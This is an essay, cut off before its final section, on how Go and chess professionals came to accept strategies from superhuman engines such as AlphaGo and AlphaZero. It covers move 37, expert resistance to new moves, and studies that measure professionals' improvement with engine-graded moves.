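# How Go and chess players came to accept superhuman strategies, and whether moral insight could be recognised in the same way

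## What happened in Go and chess when engines overtook the best players?

Go and chess are two-player board games with no element of chance and no hidden information. For most of the history of both games, the strongest human players were the highest authority on how to play. In chess that began to change in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go it changed in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles. Such programs, called engines, can also evaluate any position or move that a person enters. Some of their evaluations contradicted what professionals had long taught. Professionals at first took several of the new moves for mistakes, but within a few years they were playing such moves themselves.

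### The two games

Go comes from China and is at least 3,000 years old. Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy stone, or next to a connected group of them, captures and removes those stones. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes walling off territory, meaning areas the opponent can no longer enter, as a more common way to win than capturing stones. When both players pass, they count their points. In the simplest version, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, the komi, for moving second. The komi is 7.5 points under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules, and the half point prevents ties.

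In chess the pieces start on the board, each type moves in its own way, and the aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king from which it cannot escape. Games can also end in a draw. Strong players often draw, and many experts believe two perfect players always would. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, compared with roughly 250 and 150 in Go.

### How an engine chooses a move

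No computer can work through every continuation in either game, so an engine needs some way to judge a position without playing it out to the end. In chess, Deep Blue and its successors combined a very fast search with a scoring formula that grandmasters helped to write, with terms for the value of each piece, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Nobody managed to write such a formula for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is too subtle for such rules of thumb to succeed. The Go program GnuGo relied on a library of hand-written patterns. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recount that its programmers added a pattern whenever it blundered, but after a while the patterns began to clash and the program got worse. A later generation of engines judged a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins for each side, and this method reached strong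 amateur level.

AlphaGo replaced the hand-written knowledge with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two main ones. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which in effect produces a shortlist. The value network predicts who will win from a position. Players today know this kind of prediction as the win-rate estimate, the engine's predicted chance of winning after a given move.

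A search combines the policy and value networks. It starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so it eventually keeps returning to a move only if the positions beyond it evaluate well. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, it evaluates that position and updates Q for every move along the path. (The 2016 program averaged the value network's prediction with the result of one quick playout to the end of the game.) After many such passes, the engine plays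 the move it has visited most, so it can still choose a move with a low initial probability if the first few visits turn out well.

The first AlphaGo learned from human games before it learned from its own. Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then trained it further through self-play, in which copies of the network played each other with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss as the only feedback. The self-trained version won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated humans. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Inside the search, however, the imitative network worked better than the stronger self-trained one, which the team guessed was because people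 consider a more varied set of promising moves. The 2016 AlphaGo therefore still used a network trained on human games to suggest moves.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a single network with random settings, which played at random, and gave it nothing but the rules. The training is a loop. The engine plays itself, using the search to pick every move. Then the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

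l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term penalises wrong predictions. In the second term, π is the distribution over moves that the search produced and p is the network's distribution before the search; the term shrinks as p gets closer to π. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. The improved network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and the cycle repeats.

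After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. The team also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. This network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was a much better player and beat it within the first day of training.

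The same method then worked in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general form of AlphaGo Zero that allows for draws and scores them 0. After four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a champion engine of the older, hand-tuned kind. In a match of 100 games AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess players had by then lived with superior engines for two decades, but an engine that didn't rely on grandmasters' opinions was new to them.

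### From a private match in London to an engine at home

| Engine | Learned from human games? | Opponent | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, first version | Yes | Fan Hui, European champion | October 2015 | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, Seoul version | Yes | Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Top professionals, online | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Ke Jie, world number one | May 2017 | 3–0 |
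| AlphaGo Zero | No | Seoul version of AlphaGo | Published October 2017 | 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | No | Stockfish | Published December 2017 | 28 wins, 72 draws |

Fan Hui was the first professional to lose to a program on a full-sized board without giving it a head start, a result many had thought at least ten years off. But he held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, and his loss did not much worry the players above him. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lee and other experts expected him to win all five games in Seoul. AlphaGo won every game but the fourth. Professional commentators first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake, as DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). Lee told reporters afterwards that the program "made me realize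 that I must study Go more", as quoted in Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*.

DeepMind published its methods but never released AlphaGo, so at first professionals had only a limited number of its games to study and could only argue about the reasons for its moves. Other programmers then made similar engines available. Leela, a free engine by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, adopted AlphaGo's approach in an update in February 2017. In October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source engine that followed AlphaGo Zero's method and trained on games played on volunteers' computers. The South Korean national team trained with it. Chess players got a counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, in January 2018.

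In 2019, Wu's KataGo greatly reduced the computation the method required. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports training it from random play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, equivalent to about 1.4 years on one processor. The main AlphaZero run for Go had used about 41 years of processing time on Google's own specialised chips.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) contrasts AlphaGo, which showed only the moves it played, with Leela Zero, which also displayed the alternatives it had considered, a win-rate estimate for each, and the continuation it expected. A professional could now enter a recent game and see, move by move, where the estimate had dropped. In a 2019 interview quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, later the world's top-ranked player, said that comprehending these numbers "is the new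 way I learn". Tournament rules forbid engines during play, so players can use only what they remember or have understood.

The gap between people and engines has stayed wide. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo. He lost the first game heavily after an early move he had not expected, but won the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His win in the second game was the first by any professional over KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), but he had a two-stone handicap, so he began with two stones already on the board. Professionals have still improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin et al., 2023) found that their decisions became significantly better after superhuman engines arrived.

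### The win condition

All of this depends on Go and chess each having a win condition, a rule fixed in advance that settles who has won without anyone judging the quality of the play. A player can win with ugly moves, and two players who disagree about every move will still agree on the result.

A win condition must be exact and fixed before the game starts, but it need not be deep or permanent. Nobody saw a need for komi until the 20th century, and tournament organisers have since set it anywhere between 2.5 and 8 points. Human scoring in Go gives no definite answer if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled. People handle this without much trouble, but a program playing millions of games against itself cannot, so the AlphaGo Zero team used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a machine can apply mechanically to the final position. AlphaGo Zero acquired all its skill from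 games scored this way.

The rules of Go determine who wins a finished game, but not whether an opening move is good. When an engine gives a move a 55% win rate, it is estimating how often the player who makes it will go on to win. Professionals who doubted an estimate in 2017 could try the move against a strong opponent and count the points afterwards. They came to see that they had been wrong about some moves by the standard of winning games, which they had accepted all their lives.

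Suppose a person or a machine arrives at a moral idea that almost every thoughtful person rejects, such as that some everyday practice is a grave wrong, or that a duty most people feel bound by does not exist. The idea might be a blunder, or it might be like the moves that professionals dismissed and later played. People have changed their minds about moral questions before, but a moral disagreement has no final score to show who was right, and those who reject the idea may also reject whatever its defenders offer as evidence. Could people still come to recognise such an idea as an insight, as Go players came to recognise a good move?

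## Why did experts first take the new moves for mistakes, and were the moves new?

The most famous engine move that professionals dismissed on sight was move 37 of the second game in Seoul, on 10 March 2016. About an hour into the game, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone in a mostly empty area on the right side of the board.

### Move 37

Lee Sedol had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo put its stone diagonally next to Lee's, one line closer to the centre, a move called a shoulder hit. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, and in return the opponent gets the territory there. Players traditionally treat the third line as the line of territory and the fourth as the line of influence, meaning strength that faces the centre and becomes useful later, and they consider the two roughly balanced. A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line therefore gives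 away a narrow strip in a fair exchange. Against a stone on the fourth line, it has to go on the fifth and gives away a wider strip. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen list the fifth-line shoulder hit among the moves that contradict the traditional rule about this balance. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said in an interview that players learn the rule as children (quoted in Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

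Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play the move. Silver remembers players suspecting that the operator had made a mistake. This was reasonable, because a member of the DeepMind team sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones by hand. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to a different point. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, stopped short. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that the group spent the next hour or two trying to guess AlphaGo's plan.

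Lee thought for more than 12 of the 120 minutes he had for the game. He said later that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The play that followed did not quickly show whether the move was a mistake. Lee answered next to the new stone, each side added one more stone nearby, and AlphaGo then played on the other side of the board. Neither player had captured or threatened any stones by then. Lee resigned after move 211, and Silver credits the new stone with starting the pattern in the centre that won the game.

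KataGo, a later and stronger engine, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). But its win-rate estimate hardly changes over these few moves, and it rates Lee's reply as a good one. Move 37 was a good move that almost no professional would have considered, but other moves would have been about as good.

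After the game, DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this number came from the policy network trained on human games. The same network supplied P, the initial probability that steers the search, so AlphaGo started with the move almost ruled out. A move's bonus after N visits is proportional to P / (1 + N), so a move with a P of 50% gets about 5,000 visits before an equally well evaluated move with a P of 0.01% gets its first (0.5 / 5,000 = 0.0001). AlphaGo searched enough to reach the move anyway, and evaluated the positions that followed highly enough to keep exploring them.

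### The corner invasion and the rook's pawn

Professionals had hardly considered a fifth-line shoulder hit in such a position, but every player knew the early 3-3 invasion and had learned not to play it.

The 3-3 point lies three lines in from both edges of a corner. Players often claim a corner with a stone at the 4-4 point, one step diagonally closer to the centre, and an opponent can then invade at 3-3. The invader usually survives with a small territory in the corner, while the other player builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Teachers considered this a bad trade for the invader early in the game, when the board is still empty and a wall is most useful. They advised waiting to invade until other stones had reduced the wall's value.

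In the winter of 2016–17, AlphaGo Master played the 3-3 invasion early in online games against top professionals. Redmond reviewed the 36th game, against Gu Zihao, then one of the top 30 players in the world, and picked out the early invasion as the program's "most shocking move" (American Go E-Journal, *AGA Master Review Series, Game 36*, 2017). By 2020, according to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, strong engines were invading as early as the second move.

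Players soon became less sure which moves they could rule out. Google DeepMind (2017) quoted the world champion Zhou Ruiyang, who felt that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Fan Hui, who had lost to the first version of AlphaGo, later wrote a commentary on the games the program played against itself, in which he assured readers that White's 20th move in the third game was "no misprint" (Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*).

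In chess, AlphaZero surprised people mostly by how often it did things that grandmasters did rarely. In *Game Changer* (2019), the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe its habit of pushing a rook's pawn, at the edge of the board, far towards the enemy king. Chess teachers usually advise against this early in the game, because it uses moves that could bring out the pieces and can weaken the player's own position. AlphaZero often left the pawn there as a lasting nuisance to the enemy king. It also gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, without winning them back or forcing checkmate soon afterwards. In return, its pieces could move more freely or the enemy king was badly placed, though the benefit might take dozens of moves to appear.

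Human players had done all of this before, and sacrifices are among the most admired moves in chess. That may be why these moves met with less disbelief than move 37. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said AlphaZero had inspired his transformation as a player, according to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*.

### Game four

By the fourth game in Seoul, AlphaGo had won the first three and commentators had seen several odd moves turn out well. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of this game too. Then Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre with move 78. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016).

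AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. WFDD's *After three losses master go player score wins against computer* explains that the program overestimated its chances of winning because it had misjudged Lee's move. Demis Hassabis wrote during the game that the error came at move 79 and that AlphaGo's estimate reflected it only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

AlphaGo also played some baffling moves in this game. The commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or more of the strange strategies that had worked earlier in the week, according to the news report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*. The moves were mistakes, but the experts, who had been too quick to call a strange move an error three days earlier, now hesitated to say so.

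Lee's move is also hard to judge, and players on a Go forum argued at length over whether it worked. One poster maintained that AlphaGo had a stronger reply, while another had heard that two top Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Ke Jie, had found variations that favoured Lee (*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*). If the stronger reply holds up, Lee won with a move that could have been refuted. It was still an excellent practical choice, since he was behind and AlphaGo did not find that reply.

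Observers therefore could not reliably tell a brilliant move from a blunder by looking at it. Some moves are easier to judge than others, though. The value of a wedge in the middle of a fight depends on a limited number of sequences, which strong players can read out and discuss, even if they disagree for a while. Move 37 could not be judged this way, because its value depended on whether the shapes it led to would be useful over the next 50 or 100 moves. A professional in 2016 could judge that only by intuition formed in games where nobody played that way.

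Some moves also looked like mistakes because the audience slightly misunderstood AlphaGo's objective, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Its 167th move in game two seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators took it for a blunder. The Korean professional An Younggil suggested afterwards that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better understood as a declaration of victory.

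AlphaGo's builders were no better placed to judge. After the fourth game they admitted they were not good enough at Go to test its weaknesses themselves, WFDD reports. They searched the program for bugs that night and found none, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). The AlphaGo engineer Ioannis Antonoglou says in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that systems like this are creative but have blind spots, which can only be found by having the best human players play against them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen add that such failures are specific to a particular network and do not appear every time, so a second engine, or a second run of the same one, will often catch them.

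### Why experts resist

Experiments on chess players provide part of the explanation. In 2008 the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and was a smothered mate, a famous pattern in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. Many players found the smothered mate and could not find anything shorter, although players of the same strength found the three-move solution in a nearly identical position where the smothered mate no longer worked.

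Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which the first idea that familiar features bring to mind stops people from finding a better one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić and his colleagues also tracked the players' eyes. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had. In *Inflexibility of experts*, the researchers estimated that the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect shrank as skill increased.

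These experiments lasted minutes and concerned single positions, so they are limited evidence about a professional tradition. But the mechanism suggests why a community can miss a move for centuries. Players had an answer to a fourth-line stone that worked well enough, so they didn't look for another. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how masters passed principles to pupils, with nobody strong and persistent enough to prove the principles wrong. A professional who tried a forbidden move and lost would learn little from one game, and would probably blame the move for the loss.

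The Einstellung effect explains less well why people rejected the moves once they had seen them, as they did with move 37. I think the simplest explanation is that they were usually right to reject moves like these. Suppose that 49 out of every 50 moves that break the fifth-line rule are errors. A commentator who calls every one of them an error will be right 98% of the time, which is very good for a judgement made in a few seconds. In game two, though, the commentators gave too little weight to the player's record. A strange move from a player who nearly always plays well is much more likely to be good than one from an amateur. By game four they were taking AlphaGo's record into account, which is why its real mistakes confused them.

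Experts can also overlook a good move because it has a bad reputation. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by overbetting, which means betting far more than what is already in the pot. Its developer Noam Brown explains, in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that weak players often bet everything for no good reason, so strong players associated overbetting with bad play and long ignored it. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

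Some experts recognise an engine's idea as good and still refuse to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy board game Diplomacy, watched a program called Diplodocus win as Germany by building fleets where human players build armies. He suspects that experienced players, including himself, would do better on average by copying it. He still won't play the full opening, because it relies entirely on one ally and he hates the idea of losing a game he would otherwise do well in.

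### Three grounds for calling a move new

Whether a move is good and whether it is new are separate questions. Most moves that nobody has played are terrible, and an old move that an engine recommends may be good. The evidence for novelty comes from game records, engines that model human play, and engines trained without human games.

Game records are the most direct evidence of whether a move was new. Chess and Go players have written down their games for centuries, so a researcher can look up whether a sequence has occurred before. The Novelty Index uses these records to measure how early a game departs from every recorded sequence. Records work best for openings, where the same positions recur. By the middle of a Go game almost every position is unique, so nearly any move is new in the trivial sense that nobody has played it in that position. The more interesting claim about move 37 is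 that nobody had played that kind of move in that kind of situation, and that depends on how broadly one defines the kinds.

There are also few records of old games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found only 135 chess games from 1400 to 1800 in a large commercial database. They used entropy to measure how varied White's first moves were. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of games that begin with each move. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same variety. For the games before 1800, the entropy was 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 moves, because almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the 20th century it was 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves.

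AlphaZero, by contrast, started with all 20 legal first moves equally likely, which is 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or roughly seven or eight moves. Some of the remaining variety comes from randomness deliberately added in training. Still, human players began with one favourite and slowly added alternatives, so a move may be missing from the early records only because nobody had got round to trying it.

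A model of human play, such as the network behind the 1-in-10,000 figure, can estimate how likely a person is to play a move even in a position that has never occurred before. But that network learned mostly from players who were not professionals, and its success at guessing the most likely move doesn't show that its estimates for very unlikely moves are accurate. Unlikely moves are also more common than they sound. If 100 of the legal moves in each position had a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, a player would choose one of them on about 1 turn in 100. A player who makes 75 moves in a game would then play one in about half of all games, and it would nearly always be a blunder. The figure for move 37 is evidence that the move was new, but not that it was good. KataGo's policy network, which predicts what a search will favour instead of what a person would do, gives the same move a probability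 of roughly 25% before any search.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained without human games, so they cannot have copied their moves from people. This argument does not cover move 37, because the 2016 AlphaGo began by imitating people. Even an engine that trains alone can reach ideas that people already had. Silver describes watching this happen with joseki, the standard corner sequences that players had long regarded as fair to both sides. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that humans play, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that humans did not know.

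### Old ideas in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath and colleagues looked for human ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network. They defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, the hand-tuned engine, and they wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the concept's value from the network's internal activity:

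g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, and the probe learns w and b. The team forced most of the weights in w to be zero so that the probe could not do complicated chess calculations itself. They tested each probe on positions left out of its training and scored it with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. As a control, they ran the same procedure on the raw board to check whether the network's processing improved the predictions.

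The team found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe on the middle layers of the trained network could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, and other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. When the team used only the difference in pieces to predict AlphaZero's evaluation, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. The network learned the value of pieces first, and concepts such as king safety and mobility later. A second training run gave very similar results.

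Disagreement with human theory was harder to interpret. The team examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, usually midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search always plays the exchange out, while AlphaZero's network has to allow for it. The disagreements came from this difference, not from any superior insight by AlphaZero.

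The Berlin defence, a reply for Black in one of the oldest chess openings, was known but long underrated. Players considered it slightly worse than the usual pawn move until the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, championed it at the top level and it became fashionable. Two of four AlphaZero training runs came to prefer the Berlin, with probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two preferred the pawn move, with 89.2% and 85.8%. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the two replies. Even when an engine learns without human games, its strong preference for a move may reflect chance in its training.

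Before seeing the team's measurements, Kramnik also compared games between earlier and later versions of the same network. The version from 64,000 training steps won with long-term sacrifices that the version from 32,000 steps underestimated. The version from 128,000 steps could sometimes accept the same kind of sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material, so whether a sacrifice worked depended on how well the opponent defended.

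Because the probes begin with concepts that people already have, they can only find old ideas. They also show only correlation, so a network may hold information that tracks king safety without using it as a player would. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead compared AlphaZero's games with human games mathematically, and found features that were absent from the human ones. The paper treats this as evidence of superhuman knowledge, and reports teaching some of the resulting concepts to grandmasters. But AlphaZero evaluates every position on the assumption that both sides will play perfectly from then on. Some of these features may be missing from human games because people cannot play that way, and a plan that wins only with perfect follow-up may be a poor choice for a human player.

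## Did professional play get better, and how was that measured?

Professionals adopted many of the engines' moves after 2016. To test whether they also played better, researchers used engines to grade millions of moves from professional games. By this measure, Go players improved sharply within a few years, mostly in the opening. It is harder to establish how much the improvement helped them win.

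### Grading a move

The largest study is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, by Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 and used KataGo to grade each one. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because an earlier study by Shin and colleagues had found that most of the learning from engines occurred in those moves.

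For every position, KataGo picked its own best move after examining 10,000 continuations. The researchers then compared the win-rate estimate for that move with the estimate for the move the professional actually played. The difference gives the Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

DQI = 100 − (win rate of the engine's best move − win rate of the move played)

If the best move would leave a player with a 55% chance of winning and the player chooses one that leaves 52%, the move loses 3 percentage points and its DQI is 97. The engine's choice scores 100 even in a lost position, because the index measures only the winning chance lost on that turn.

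The index works best while a game is close. A player who is far ahead can waste several points of territory and still have a 99% chance of winning, so the DQI hardly registers the waste.

### A flat line, then a rise

The team took each player's median DQI for each year and estimated how far each year differed from 1950, holding the player constant. To the researchers' surprise, the estimates hardly changed for 66 years, except possibly for a slight improvement in the first ten moves during the 1980s that did not last. After 2016 and 2017, the estimates rose steeply.

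Holding the player constant means comparing each player's moves with the same player's moves in other years. This keeps the line from shifting just because stronger or weaker players entered the database, but it can also miss improvement between generations. If each generation had been slightly better than the last, while nobody improved much during a career, the gain would be counted as a difference between players and the line for the years would stay flat. The flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that play had not improved since 1950, while the rise is stronger evidence of improvement because it shows that people who were already professionals got better.

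### Were the new moves the better ones?

The paper's title attributes the improvement to novelty, which the team measured with the Novelty Index. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not already in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50, and one where it comes at move 25 scores 35. The index tends to fall over the decades because, as the record grows, it becomes harder to do something new early in a game. It jumped after 2016 and 2017, so players were playing new sequences earlier in the game, even though openings as a whole became less varied.

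To connect novelty with quality, the team fitted an equation to all 5,857,513 moves:

DQI = β₁ · After + β₂ · New + β₃ · (After × New) + player effect + move-number effect

*After* is 1 for moves played since superhuman engines arrived and 0 for earlier ones. *New* is 1 for the move that first took its game off the record and 0 for every other move. The move-number effect means that the equation compares a new tenth move with other tenth moves, and not with moves from a different stage of the game. The estimates were β₁ = 0.598, β₂ = −0.608 and β₃ = 0.515. Adding them up gives the average score of each kind of move, relative to familiar moves before engines:

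| | Before engines | After engines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |
| New moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| New moves minus other moves | −0.608 | −0.093 | +0.515 |

Before engines, a new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, as one would expect, since earlier players had already discarded many of the bad alternatives. After engines arrived, both kinds of move improved, but new moves improved more, narrowing the gap to about 0.09 points. The researchers write in their abstract that novel decisions "became associated with higher decision quality", which a reader could easily but mistakenly take to mean that new moves had overtaken familiar ones.

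New moves also account for little of the overall rise. Each game has only one move that first departs from previously recorded games, so the first 60 moves contain one new move and 59 others. If the 59 gained about 0.6 points each and the new one gained 1.1, the new move contributed roughly 3% of the total. It could also have led to positions in which the following moves were better, but the regression cannot show this. The researchers leave open whether engines increased novelty and novelty then improved play.

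### Could players have raised their scores from memory?

A professional could score well by memorising an engine's moves without understanding them. The team tried several ways to separate memory from judgement.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement, so the gains did not come only from players copying that choice. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because engines display several candidate moves and players can memorise the second-best one too.

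They also split the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a position not found in earlier recorded professional games, but the quality of moves 21 to 50 still improved. Memory could explain part of this improvement, because players learn corner sequences by heart and a new board position can still contain a familiar corner.

The team also tested how well players replied when an opponent departed from KataGo's first choices. For example, both players might follow those choices for two moves before Black plays something else. If White had memorised only the main line, White would then have to think unaided. These replies had improved as well. Of the tests on quality, this one comes closest to what a teacher would want to know, though players can also look up answers to the common deviations.

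A move that is new to the human record may be one the player saw on an engine at home, so the team checked novelty in two ways. First, it looked at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these also came earlier in the game than before. Second, it had an engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, as if they came from just before superhuman engines arrived. It then recalculated the index, so that any move players had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed, but 600,000 moves are a small sample of what professionals could have seen in years of private study.

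The tests show that players did not improve only by memorising the engine's top moves, but they do not measure how much of the improvement came from memory.

### Who improved, and what that says about the cause

Comparing play before and after engines arrived cannot separate their effect from other changes at about the same time. Choi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of engines by comparing players who had probably used them to different extents.

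Researchers used the Go engine Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves, the first 30 of each of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. They dated the change to February 2017, when Leela adopted AlphaGo's approach. Before then, the average move lowered the player's win rate by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, and later by as much as 1.3 points. Players had already been improving before Leela's update, but by only about 0.007 points per quarter, compared with about 0.12 points per quarter after it.

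Players also made fewer serious errors. Choi and colleagues found that moves lowering the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points became a third less common. The worst single mistake in a game shrank by about a fifth.

The gains were largest in the first 30 moves. For instance, younger players improved more than older ones by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but by only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move after move 30. Shin and colleagues also found that Korean professionals improved over their own first 50 moves but not later.

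One likely reason is that a lesson about the opening applies to many more games than a lesson about a later position. Players had also relied on convention in the opening because nobody could calculate the consequences, whereas strong players can calculate more by the middle of a game.

The improvement differed between groups in several ways:

- **Age.** Players under 27 in February 2017 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel until then.
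- **Country.** Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players. AlphaGo never played a match in Japan, and on Google's index of search interest in AlphaGo, Japan scored 4 against 92 for South Korea and 100 for China.
- **Rank.** Weaker professionals gained slightly more. The bottom fifth improved by up to 49.3% and the top tenth by up to 44.8%, so even the best players had a lot to learn.

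The age comparison is a difference-in-differences design. It subtracts the older players' gain from the younger players' gain, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the usual komi, cancels out. A rival explanation would have to account for why the improvement began in 2017 and why it was larger among the young, and larger in China and South Korea than in Japan.

Choi and colleagues had no record of who used engines, and by 2019 engines had influenced every group of professionals. Older players learned from engines too, so the difference between younger and older players probably understates the effect. The researchers also looked at Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015 that was well below professional strength. Move quality did not improve after its release, which suggests that professionals needed a program stronger than themselves, not just more practice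 against a computer.

Military service in South Korea allowed a sharper comparison. Shin and colleagues followed 357 Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020, some of whom served in the army for part of that time. Most of the soldiers stayed on base, got leave every other month and had no computer powerful enough to run a strong engine. After Leela Zero came out in October 2017, civilians improved markedly, while soldiers showed no clear improvement.

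However, soldiers also lost much of their ordinary practice and played at most one tournament game a month, so the lack of engines was not the only difference between them and other players. Figures for a smaller group are also noisier, which makes a modest improvement harder to detect.

The two studies date the change to February and October 2017, but the difference is small. Choi and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after Leela's update, so most of the improvement in their data also came later.

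### Why chess shows no such jump

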